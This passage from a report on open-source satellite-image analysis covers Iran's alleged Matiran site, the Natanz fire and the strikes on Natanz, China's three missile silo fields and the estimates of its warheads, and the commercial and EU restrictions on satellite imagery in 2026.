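| Access for lorries | A sunken road at Natanz | No tunnel entrance, and no motor vehicle in more than a dozen pictures |

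These signs are strong evidence against a full-sized plant. They are weaker evidence against a small laboratory, which would need little power and few deliveries, and the NCRI had spoken of research and development. Baxter himself conceded the point about deliveries. Lewis, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, concludes that the pictures raised serious doubts about the claim but did not conclusively disprove it.

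Other evidence closed most of that gap. Tamara Patton, a researcher, built computer models of known centrifuge plants and found that the equipment would hardly fit into the four narrow halls the NCRI described. When analysts traced the photograph of the lead door to the website of a company that makes safes, the NCRI released its own copy to show that it hadn't downloaded the picture. But the full picture included windows, so the door was not underground, and the surroundings matched other photographs of the company's factory. An enrichment plant also has little need for a lead door, because a few sheets of paper stop the alpha radiation from uranium.

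Lewis also found a man who had visited Matiran the year before and uploaded his GPS tracks to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. The tracks showed that he had driven without stopping past the places where the NCRI had reported roadblocks. When Lewis wrote to him, the man confirmed what the company made and said that foreign contractors came and went.

Lewis compares the episode with Kumchang-ri in North Korea. In 1998 someone leaked to the *New York Times* that American analysts suspected a secret reactor under a mountain there. The Clinton administration spent months negotiating access, and its inspectors found tunnels unsuited to a reactor. Lewis writes that the 2015 story, by contrast, died almost as soon as he published, and that people believed the US government when it rejected the claim.

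The order of events suggests that Lewis's column played a smaller role. The day after the NCRI's press conference, Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that the site was one "that we are well aware of", The Washington Times (2015) reported. A day later the State Department cast doubt on the allegation, according to a *USA Today* story listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Daily News* (2015). Lewis's column did not appear until March. The government had evidently reached its view without him, but it had shown the public very little evidence, and Lewis supplied evidence that a journalist or a foreign diplomat could check.

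### The fire of July 2020

On 2 July 2020 fire broke out at Natanz in what Iran described as an industrial shed. Within hours two analysts had independently identified the building as a workshop for assembling centrifuges. The Associated Press (2020) reported that Fabian Hinz, then at the Martin Center, used satellite images and an Iranian television programme about the workshop. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security matched a photograph from Iran's atomic energy organisation to the building in satellite images, according to its report *Mysterious Fire and Explosion in the New Natanz Advanced Centrifuge Assembly Facility*.

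Sharper pictures later showed debris hundreds of feet from the building, which made Hinz think that something had exploded inside it (Brumfiel, *Satellite Images Reveal Damage At Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2020). Albright, Burkhard and Pabian judged the damage to the main hall "likely irreparable" and thought they could see a crater at one corner (*Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*, 2020).

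They revised their account the next day, after Maxar released a new image. The Institute paired it with earlier images taken from other angles, which gave an impression of depth, as two eyes do, and revealed something below ground level that no single image had shown. *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) explained the change and asked readers for corrections.

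On 5 July an Iranian nuclear official acknowledged significant damage that could slow work on advanced centrifuges, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hints a cyber attack caused fire at nuclear facility* (2020). On 6 September Iran confirmed sabotage, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Mysterious Explosions Rock Iran*. The pictures could support the idea of an explosion but not identify a saboteur.

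Iran then began building a replacement underground. *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes how researchers dated the start of work to between 30 August and 14 September 2020. They tracked new roads and growing mounds of soil, and three months later counted nine times as many vehicles at the site. An underground plant is easiest to study during construction, because once the builders have closed the roof or finished the tunnels, analysts can see mainly entrances, vents and traffic.

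### Where the Institute has gone wrong

The Institute for Science and International Security has also misread pictures. In January 2021 it saw a cover over an excavation near Sanjarian, a site it already distrusted because of Iran's past deception there, and thought Iran was trying to hide something. A television crew had put up the cover while filming a series. The Institute explained the mistake in *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*, but defended its wider suspicion, arguing that Iran had repeatedly lied to the IAEA about undeclared nuclear work.

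The defence is partly reasonable. Iran's record is a reason to keep watching Sanjarian, but it doesn't make a cover over a hole stronger evidence. Film crews, builders and archaeologists also cover holes. An analyst who expects concealment is inclined to see it, and in this case the filming location was 100 metres from the suspect site, across a dry riverbed.

Another dispute concerns "breakout", a rush to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb before anyone can intervene. During the 2014 negotiations, the Institute argued for limits on Iran's enrichment capacity because they would make a breakout take longer. Arms Control Law's *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?* (2014) cites Lewis against that argument. Breakout estimates are most useful if Iran would use a plant that inspectors know about. Albright and Hinderstein had themselves warned in 2003 that Iran could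 build a much smaller secret plant, and in 2009 Iran announced that it was building a second enrichment site, now known as Fordow, near Qom.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on the weekend of 21 and 22 June. President Trump announced that they had "completely and totally obliterated" the main enrichment sites. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a preliminary assessment, which leaked within days, that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months. Neither claim came with enough evidence for outsiders to test it, so they turned to satellite images.

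Pictures clearly showed the buildings above ground at Natanz, and the Institute reported the destruction of the pilot plant and of the site's electrical equipment on the first day. The main plant was underground, where nobody outside Iran could see the centrifuges. The Institute inferred, soundly, that the loss of power had probably damaged them, because centrifuges spin so fast that a sudden stop can wreck them. Pictures from 14 June also showed two or three small craters.

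The Institute combined several sources to assess the American strike on Fordow, which lies inside a mountain. It laid a floor plan of the plant over a satellite image and lined the two up at the tunnel entrances. The plan included a ventilation system, and images from years earlier showed Iran building part of that system into the mountain and then covering it up. The American bombs had left holes at the same spot. Albright described this analysis in PBS's *Analyzing damage to Iran's nuclear program with former arms inspector David Albright*. The match is good evidence that the bombs hit a weak point, but the image doesn't show what happened in the hall below, which depends on how deep the bombs went and how the blast spread.

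Albright was nevertheless fairly confident, saying in the FDD podcast of 23 June that the strikes had "pretty much" destroyed the underground plant at Natanz. Early in the 2026 war, The Express Tribune (2026) was more cautious, describing the pilot plant as destroyed but the underground halls as "at least badly damaged".

Albright also estimated a shorter delay than the president did. He thought that Iran might have needed six months to build a reliable bomb before the strikes, and that the strikes had added several months, but not two years. At Isfahan, Israel had hit the plants that make uranium gas for centrifuges and uranium metal for warheads. Albright considered the loss of the metal plant a serious bottleneck, but he didn't know whether Iran still had similar equipment in storage from its earlier weapons programme.

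The Institute had earlier been more pessimistic about bombing. In 2003 Albright and Hinderstein wrote that Iran's centrifuge programme was too dispersed for air strikes to end it. *Can military strikes destroy Iran's gas centrifuge program?* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008) answered "Probably not." In 2025 Albright called the campaign very successful. These judgements can be reconciled, because he also said that the rest of the programme still had to be found and eliminated, by force or diplomacy. But "successful" then means that Iran lost plants and time without losing the ability to make a bomb.

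### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, but most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, when the useful isotope is still rare. Albright estimates that uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A fairly small number of surviving centrifuges could do the rest.

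Albright said that a couple of years earlier, when the IAEA was still reporting such details, a single building at Isfahan had held 85% of Iran's uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Israel targeted that building in its first attack on Isfahan, but Albright assumed that Iran had already moved the material from there and from Fordow. When his host asked about satellite pictures of trucks at Natanz shortly before the bombing, Albright said he did not know what they had carried. Satellite images can show a truck arriving at a tunnel, but not what it is carrying or whether the containers inside it are full.

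Inspectors could settle the question by counting the uranium containers and measuring their contents, but Iran did not let them back into the bombed sites after June 2025. When the next war began on 28 February 2026, the IAEA had no staff in the country. An Iranian envoy told Reuters that attackers had hit Natanz again, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said his staff were watching satellite images closely. Vantor's *When Events Can Be Seen from Space* (2026) included a picture of Natanz taken on 7 March, but restrictions on satellite images that year reduced what outsiders could see. For the bombed sites, inspectors now depended largely on the same kind of evidence as the private groups. Satellite images would show new craters or a blocked tunnel, but not 440 kilograms of uranium in storage.

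## China's missile silos and the counting of warheads

On 30 June 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen, in the north-western province of Gansu. A silo is an underground shaft for launching a missile. Decker Eveleth had found the site in satellite pictures. He was an undergraduate at Reed College, according to The National Interest's *Obstacle or Opportunity For U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Arms Control?*, and worked on the find with Jeffrey Lewis of the Martin Center.

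In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had around 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States. The Yumen field alone had room for more than that. Other analysts announced a similar field near Hami in July and a third near Ordos in August. They could count the silos fairly well, but they couldn't tell which silos held missiles or how many warheads, if any, each missile carried. Most of the later uncertainty about China's arsenal comes from those two unknowns.

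### Domes in the desert

Lewis and Eveleth say in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that they could not have found the Yumen site without Planet's near-daily images at three-metre resolution. They estimate that the site covers roughly 700 square miles. A single high-resolution image covers about 30, so an analyst would have needed at least 24 of them and a reason to order them.

The builders had put large domes over the silo pits, which made the sites easier to spot in satellite images with three-metre pixels, where nobody can recognise a silo itself. Arms Control Wonk (2021), Lewis's podcast, called the domes "Bouncy Castles of Death". *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes two dome designs. The longer one covers about 4,925 square metres, a little less than an American football field. It fills nearly 550 pixels in a three-metre image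 and about 50 in Sentinel-2's ten-metre images.

Analysts recognised the domes because they had seen them at Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists had described new silos there in September 2019, and the Pentagon credited the discovery in its 2020 report to Congress, according to the federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Parts of the silos lay in the open beside the domes at Jilantai, and some pictures of Yumen showed a round pit before the dome went up. The Yumen domes stood about three kilometres apart, and trenches, presumably for cables, linked groups of ten to what may have been launch control centres.

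Lewis and Eveleth initially said that work at Yumen had begun after February 2021. They then went back through older images, found construction from March 2020 that they had overlooked, and published a correction.

Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found the Hami field next, about 380 kilometres from Yumen, and Planet supplied sharper satellite images of it. *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported domes over at least 14 silos and cleared ground for 19 more. The outline of the grid suggested an eventual total of about 110 silos, so FAS inferred more than two-thirds of them from the layout.

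Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, made the third discovery. His *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* used free Sentinel-2 images from May to August 2021 to locate a field near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. This doesn't quite refute Lewis and Eveleth's point about needing Planet, because Lee already knew what pattern to look for. Alert 5's *China building third ICBM silo site in Inner Mongolia* reported that he counted 29 sites, 13 of them under domes.

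The dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, and the latest counts come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

| Field | Published | First count | Count in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 30 June 2021, Martin Center | 119 or 120 | 120 |
| Hami | 26 July 2021, FAS | 33 visible, about 110 expected | 110 |
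| Ordos, also called Yulin | 12 August 2021, US Air Force institute | 29 visible | 90 |

Hami's regular grid made it easy to predict. Ordos has a looser layout, and Kristensen and Korda (2021) saw only about 40 silos there that September. They warned that the field could grow, and it more than doubled. Pentagon officials' estimate of the total was not much better. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the three fields would house 350 to 400 missiles, whereas analysts now count 320 silos.

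### Silos or wind turbines

The Global Times, a Chinese state-owned tabloid, wrote that some people in China thought the supposed silos might be foundations for wind turbines, Arise News reported. The idea had some basis, since Gansu has some of China's largest wind farms. Like a silo field, a wind farm under construction has round holes at regular intervals, new roads and buried cables, so these features are poor evidence for either explanation.

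The domes are much better evidence against the wind-farm theory. FAS found that the builders usually cleared a space and put up a dome before doing most of the digging. Several pictures show semicircular forms that workers may have lowered into the hole to make the shaft walls. After some months the builders removed the dome and finished the less sensitive parts in the open. A turbine foundation is a concrete slab that builders have little reason to hide, and developers seldom leave three kilometres between turbines. The same domes appeared at Jilantai, where silo parts were visible, which makes the wind-farm theory very hard to sustain.

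Later events made the wind turbine claim even harder to believe. In April and May 2024 FAS saw covers over more than 30 of the Yumen silos. Kristensen and colleagues connect these to American intelligence reports that corruption had left silos with lids that did not work properly. They note that the Chinese government has barely acknowledged the three silo fields but has not denied building them. The Global Times itself later weakened the wind turbine claim by warning that American pressure would give China a "sense of urgency" about building up its nuclear deterrent.

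### "Keep looking"

Newser's *Researchers See Signs of New Nuclear Missile Silos in China* (2021) summed up the Defense Department's response to FAS's Hami findings as "This is what we've been warning about". Admiral Charles Richard, the head of Strategic Command, had said early that year that he expected China's stockpile to double within a decade, and perhaps to triple or quadruple. But he was predicting how many warheads China would have, and his warning would not have helped anyone find a silo.

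On 12 August Richard suggested that people who enjoyed looking at commercial images of China should "keep looking". That day, Pentagon officials described a third field but would not say where it was, and Lee's institute published the location, as The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* noted. The government therefore almost certainly knew about Ordos before the public did. There is less direct evidence that it knew about Yumen and Hami, but an intelligence service that had been following the silos at Jilantai would probably not have missed two fields of such size.

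The Pentagon's December 2025 report was its first to give the location and layout of the three fields, according to The Washington Times (2025). By then the locations had been in newspapers for more than four years, and an Air Force institute had published the coordinates of the Ordos field. Protecting secret sources may explain why the Pentagon did not disclose the fields before June 2021, but it cannot explain why official maps omitted them after that.

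The one important new claim in the Pentagon's December 2025 report was that China had "likely loaded more than 100" of the silos with solid-fuel DF-31-class ICBMs. According to Taiwan News, the Pentagon had previously reported the silo fields without saying how many missiles were loaded.

FAS has not been able to confirm the loading. It saw no widespread loading at any of the fields in images from several satellite companies, and the covers at Yumen in 2024 were too low for loading. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026) suggests that the Pentagon may have relied on informants or intercepted signals, which is quite possible. A crew can load a missile between two satellite passes, so the lack of images is only modest evidence against the claim, but outsiders have no evidence for it that they can check.

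### The Nuclear Notebook

Since 1987 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has carried the Nuclear Notebook, a column that estimates the arsenals of nuclear-armed states. FAS staff now write it. China has never disclosed how many warheads it has, so the team starts by identifying missile bases in satellite pictures, matching them with parade footage and Chinese documents, and counting the garages for mobile launchers. Chinese bases increasingly follow standard layouts, which makes this work easier.

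The team then decides how many launchers have a nuclear role and how many warheads each missile carries, based on official statements, other analysts' work and, where possible, private conversations with officials. An outsider can repeat the count of garages but cannot check the private conversations. Kristensen and colleagues say they are more confident in their estimate for China than in those for Pakistan, India, Israel or North Korea, but less confident than in those for the United States, Britain, France or Russia.

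Their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), works out as follows.

| Force | Launchers | Warheads per launcher | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 regional missiles | 300 | One on about a third of them | 100 |
| DF-5 missiles in older or rebuilt silos | 23 | One, or up to five on 12 of them | 71 |
| Mobile DF-31 missiles | 104 | One | 104 |
| Mobile DF-41 missiles | 28 | Three | 84 |
| The three new silo fields | 320 | One for fewer than half of the silos | 150 |
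| Submarine missiles | 72 | One | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | One on average | 20 |
| Warheads made for launchers not yet in service | | | 19 |
| Total | | | 620 |

The figure for the new silos is the least well supported in the table. Kristensen and colleagues say they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads unless they assign up to 160 to the silos. They assign 150 because they think China has made about half of the warheads it will eventually put there. Excluding those 150 and the 19 for future launchers, their table lists 451 warheads.

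The agreement between FAS and the Pentagon is weaker evidence than it looks, because FAS chose one of its larger numbers partly to fit the Pentagon's total. The match between FAS's estimate of the American stockpile and the declassified figure was a real test, because FAS had made its estimate first. Its estimate for China can't be tested that way until China or the United States publishes more.

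The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives 620, as of January 2026. But Kristensen and Korda (2026) wrote SIPRI's chapter, *World nuclear forces*, so its figure isn't a third independent estimate. The Notebook team warns of an "echo chamber" in which governments and private analysts build on each other's figures without readers noticing. In a small example from SIPRI, the chapter attributes to the Pentagon the claim that China had loaded more than 100 missiles. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI's press release for the same yearbook, states without attribution that China had loaded "hundreds".

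### From silos to warheads

The calculation for the new fields needs only one line:

warheads = silos × share holding a missile × warheads per missile

In July 2021 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calculated how many warheads China could have on ICBMs if it filled the roughly 230 silos at Yumen and Hami. China then had about 185 warheads on ICBMs. One warhead for each new silo would raise the total to 415, and three would raise it above 870. The difference between those two totals was larger than China's entire arsenal, which FAS estimated at 350 warheads.

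The same method works for all 320 silos. Subtracting the silos' 150 warheads from the FAS estimate leaves 470 for the rest of the arsenal, and the table adds different warhead counts for the silos to that number.

| Assumption | Missiles | Warheads on each | Warheads for the fields | Whole arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missile for every 23 silos | 14 | 1 | 14 | 484 |
| The Pentagon's minimum for loaded silos | 100 | 1 | 100 | 570 |
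| FAS estimate for 2026 | 150 | 1 | 150 | 620 |
| Every silo filled, single warheads | 320 | 1 | 320 | 790 |
| Every silo filled, three warheads | 320 | 3 | 960 | 1,430 |

The assumption of one missile for every 23 silos comes from an American plan in the late 1970s to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. Lewis thought in 2021 that China was probably doing something similar, partly because the layout at Yumen resembled the American one. Eveleth took no side. China had used decoys before, digging shallow fake silos for its DF-5 missiles. If the Pentagon is right that more than 100 silos hold missiles, China is not copying the American ratio, but two-thirds of the silos could still be empty.

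The type of missile affects the warhead count even more. In 2021 Lewis and Eveleth expected the silos to hold the DF-41, which can carry several warheads, and so did the Pentagon officials who spoke about the third field. The Pentagon now thinks the silos are for the DF-31 class. FAS counts one warhead for each of those missiles, although a head of Strategic Command suggested in 2023 that one version could carry more. Pictures of closed silos cannot show how many warheads each missile carries. If every silo were full, three warheads per missile instead of one would add 640 warheads, more than China's entire estimated arsenal today.

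A silo that holds a missile may still have no warhead in it. Kristensen and Korda think that China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, and that perhaps 34 at most were deployed in January 2026. The totals therefore consist mostly of warheads that China would need time to mount on missiles in a crisis.

### A thousand by 2030

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Filling every new silo with a single-warhead missile would bring the FAS total only to 790. The other 210 or more warheads would have to come from additional submarines, bombers, DF-5s and mobile missiles, or from silo missiles with more than one warhead.

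China would also have to add warheads faster. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* points out that SIPRI's estimates imply an increase of about 20 in 2025. Going from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 in January 2030 would take 95 a year. The stockpile has grown faster than that before, roughly tripling between 2020 and 2024 by the Pentagon's figures. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. The same line gives 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection the Pentagon has since dropped. The researchers call that path feasible but uncertain.

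Past forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's count was still in the low 200s in 2020. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) started from the FAS figure of 350 and gave 620 as its low case for 2030. FAS estimates that China reached that number in 2026, four years earlier.

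### What went wrong in 2011

China's plutonium stock provides a rough check on all these numbers. China is thought to have stopped making large quantities of plutonium for weapons by the early 1990s. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, that China had about 2.9 tonnes available for weapons in 2023, along with 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. They think this could support about 1,000 warheads, with about 2.9 kilograms of plutonium in each. China would have to produce more plutonium to build many more warheads than that.

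In 2011, a Georgetown University professor suggested that China was hiding thousands of extra warheads in tunnels. If China had 3,000 warheads, for example, its estimated plutonium stock would have provided less than a kilogram for each. That does not strictly rule out such an arsenal, since a bomb can use uranium instead and outsiders can only estimate China's stocks. But anyone proposing that number would have needed to explain where the material came from.

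The tunnels were also a poor basis for an estimate. China does hide missile launchers in some of them, but a kilometre of tunnel may hold many missiles, a few lorries or nothing. A silo holds at most one missile, so the 320 silos in the new fields can hold no more than 320 missiles. The silo analysts still had to guess the number of warheads, but they published the multiplier, so a reader who doubts that each missile carries three warheads can redo the calculation with one. FAS also gave the low and high results side by side and wrote that nobody outside China knew which was closer.

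Some of FAS's critics think it guesses too low. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that analysts "left of center", including FAS, have understated China's progress in designing warheads. It bases this on a book by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher who has studied China's nuclear tests. The complaint has some force, because smaller warheads make it easier to put several on one missile. FAS has since drawn on Zhang's research and now accepts that China has smaller designs, though it still assumes that each DF-31 carries one warhead.

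Zhang does not share the alarm that his work has caused others. In *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), he disputes the view, common in Washington, that China is rushing to reach nuclear parity with the United States. He argues from Chinese sources that China's leaders have long sized their force according to whom they see as the main adversary. Satellite images are little help in determining China's motives. In 2021 FAS listed nine possible motives for the silos, from surviving a first strike to national prestige, and the images are compatible with all of them.

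### Evidence for the other side

FAS supports arms control, as do some of the foundations that fund it, so the silos put it in an awkward position. Korda and Kristensen recognised this when they announced the Hami field, days before American and Russian officials were due to discuss arms control. They predicted that the silos would "embolden arguments that arms control and constraints are naïve".

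In August 2021 the Heritage Foundation's *Beijing’s Bomb Buildup-Continues as Third New ICBM Field Uncovered* used the discovery of three Chinese silo fields to argue that "Business as usual will not work". SIPRI reported that by 2026 advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States were citing China's deployments as a reason to put more warheads on American missiles and to reactivate empty launchers. In 2021 the Global Times had accused American institutes of hyping the silos to give Washington "more reason" to upgrade its arsenal. The accusation was wrong about FAS's motives, since FAS argued in its post on the silos against responding with more weapons, but it fairly described how others used the findings.

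It is less clear that staying quiet would have helped. Strategic Command was already warning of rapid growth, and an Air Force institute published the Ordos field without any help from arms control groups, so the case for more American weapons would have been made anyway. The private groups made the warnings more credible, because 120 domes that anyone can look at are much harder to dismiss than a forecast from an admiral who is also asking for new missiles. As a result, opponents of an American build-up lost the ability to say that the Pentagon was making it up, though that claim would have been false.

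The same analysts also gave reasons not to overstate China's buildup. Kristensen and colleagues note that even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half of the current American stockpile, and that they have seen nothing to suggest China will reach parity. Lewis raised the possibility of empty silos on the day the story broke. A group that published only the findings that suited its cause would soon have struggled to persuade anyone of either point.

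The discoveries have had little visible effect in Beijing. In 2021 FAS proposed that Washington offer to discuss limits on US missile defences in exchange for limits on Chinese forces. China says those defences threaten its ability to retaliate. Four years later the Pentagon reported that China still had "no appetite" for comprehensive arms control talks. When Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin prepared to meet in Shenzhen in November 2026, journalists could compare the private estimate of 620 Chinese warheads with about 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. A senior American official said no deal was expected.

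## The satellite-image restrictions of 2026

Lewis and Eveleth found the Yumen silos because Planet was selling near-daily pictures of the whole desert. In March 2026 the company began holding back new pictures of the Middle East, and in April it stopped releasing them regularly. Private groups can study a nuclear site without any government's permission, but they need images, and the US government licenses the main sellers and buys a great deal from them. The IAEA's inspectors, still shut out of Iran's bombed sites, also needed images.

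### Planet's holds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. That day a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people. President Trump denied that the missile was American. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how reporters used satellite pictures to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible. On 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), the Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack.

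On 6 March Planet told customers that it would delay new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Energy Daily's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026) reported that the first delay did not cover Iran. Within a week Planet extended the delay to fourteen days and expanded it to cover all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CJR dates the extension to 11 March, while the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* gives 9 March. Planet insisted at the time that no government had told it to restrict images, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

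On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely and "voluntarily". The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reported that Planet expected the hold to last until the war ended and backdated it to 9 March. Under the fourteen-day rule, customers should already have been able to see pictures taken up to about 21 March, so the new hold also covered nearly two weeks of images that were no longer under the old one.

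Planet said it would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. This is some help to analysts who already suspect a particular building, but little to those searching thousands of square kilometres for something unexpected, which is how the Chinese silos were found. If Planet gives an image to only one group, nobody else can repeat that group's work.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reported that the United States resumed its attacks on Iran two days later. By 28 August there were again restrictions on images of Iran and Gaza, according to Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026).

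The limits reported as new in November were therefore at least ten weeks old. The headlines followed a *New York Times* opinion video of 11 November, which is summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Planet had told its clients that it was restricting images over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon at the government's request. Abdel-Ghani gives no starting date, and Planet may never have fully lifted the spring restrictions. On 30 November Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) described limits that also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) was still reporting restrictions on 2 December.

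### Vantor's controls

Vantor, the other large American supplier, restricts access mainly by customer rather than by date. During a conflict, it may limit who can order new images or buy existing ones of places where American and allied forces are operating or that an adversary is attacking. In March it confirmed that it was applying such controls to parts of the Middle East. It said the decision was its own, and in April it told Reuters that the US government had not contacted it.

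Vantor's denial does not fit well with Planet's statement that Washington had asked every provider. Officials may have seen no need to ask a company whose rules already did what they wanted, or Planet may have described the request too broadly. The Pentagon and several other agencies declined to comment on the restrictions, so the public knows of the request only from Planet.

Vantor promised journalists no delay on pictures of Iran, but said it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. CJR reports that the images Vantor released to the media at large in the war's early days mostly showed damage to Iranian sites. Those pictures may all be accurate, but someone who relied on them alone would get a one-sided view of the damage.

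### Europe's one-day delay

As the American companies cut back, analysts turned to the European Union's free Sentinel images, which normally go online within hours. Bellingcat, an open-source investigative group, found that these were arriving late too. *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026) identified four areas where the EU was holding images for 24 hours.

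| Area | Start of the delay | Images affected |
|---|---|---|
| Red Sea | 2025 | Sentinel-2 (optical) |
| Gulf of Aden and western Arabian Sea | 2025 | Sentinel-2 |
| Eastern Mediterranean, all of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 28 March 2026 | Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-1 (radar) |
| Gulf of Oman | 15 July 2026 | Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-1 |

Bellingcat compared when a satellite took each picture with when the picture became available, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). Outsiders can therefore repeat this work. Researchers had noticed the gaps in Red Sea imagery in the spring of 2025, during American strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* suggested then that the aim might be to give the Houthis only outdated ship positions.

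An EU spokesperson told Williams that the delay over Gaza was related to the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours, and not to events in Gaza. The shape of the delayed area gives this some support. On 26 October a satellite photographed Hebron, in the West Bank, where Israeli forces had recently demolished homes. Images of the eastern half of the city appeared as usual, and images of the western half appeared a day later. This split fits a decision to block whole image tiles to cover the sea much better than it fits an attempt to hide Hebron. The delay still slowed anyone checking on the demolitions.

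The EU announced only one of the four delays, and then withdrew the announcement. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) records that the United States asked on 26 May for a 24-hour delay over part of the Gulf of Oman. The member states' ambassadors on security policy backed the request on 10 June. The Council adopted the decision on 13 July and published it the next day. The five coordinates in the annex enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometres of open sea, but Williams found the delay in force over a larger area.

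On 29 July the Council of the European Union declared the publication null and void in a one-sentence notice, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The notice annuls only the publication, although some news reports took it to mean that the Council had cancelled the decision itself. Williams found that the delay continued, so the EU seems to have kept the rule while withdrawing the text.

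A week after Bellingcat published, the European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures". It would not say where they applied, and a spokesperson said such procedures stay unpublished unless the Council decides otherwise, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). The governments had a decent reason to delay images of a war zone by a day. It is harder to see what they protected by hiding the delay, since anyone using Sentinel images to plan an attack would have noticed it.

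### Shutter control and the polite request

Since 1992 every American company that runs an imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department. A clause in the licence, known as shutter control, lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press.

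According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country at high resolution, so the Pentagon was able to buy all its available time instead. In 2020 the government narrowed its powers, accepting that foreign satellites could collect much of the same data. An order to an American company achieves little if a Korean or French one will sell the same picture. The change also limited any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

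That last condition may help explain why the US government requested the restrictions instead of ordering them. An order covering the whole Gulf with no end date would be hard to reconcile with it. A company that agrees to a request can withhold as much as it likes for as long as it likes, without the government having to defend an order.

Companies have good reasons to agree. In HeadTopics' *Satelliti e Iran*, Joseph Clark, a journalist at *The Economist*, points out that the US government is their main customer. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and grew by more than 50% last year. The companies also know that the government can back its request with its licensing power. According to an AFP report in ETV Bharat, *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026), licensed companies set up their own restrictions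 to avoid sanctions.

None of this proves that Planet acted against its own judgement. Planet says it had already chosen a two-week hold before the request that it made public. But a company in this position may comply with a request without being threatened.

The government may soon make the arrangement more formal. Abdel-Ghani reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. If the plan let officials write the same restrictions into contracts that the companies depend on, the limits in the 2020 rules would matter less.

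### Two weeks or indefinitely

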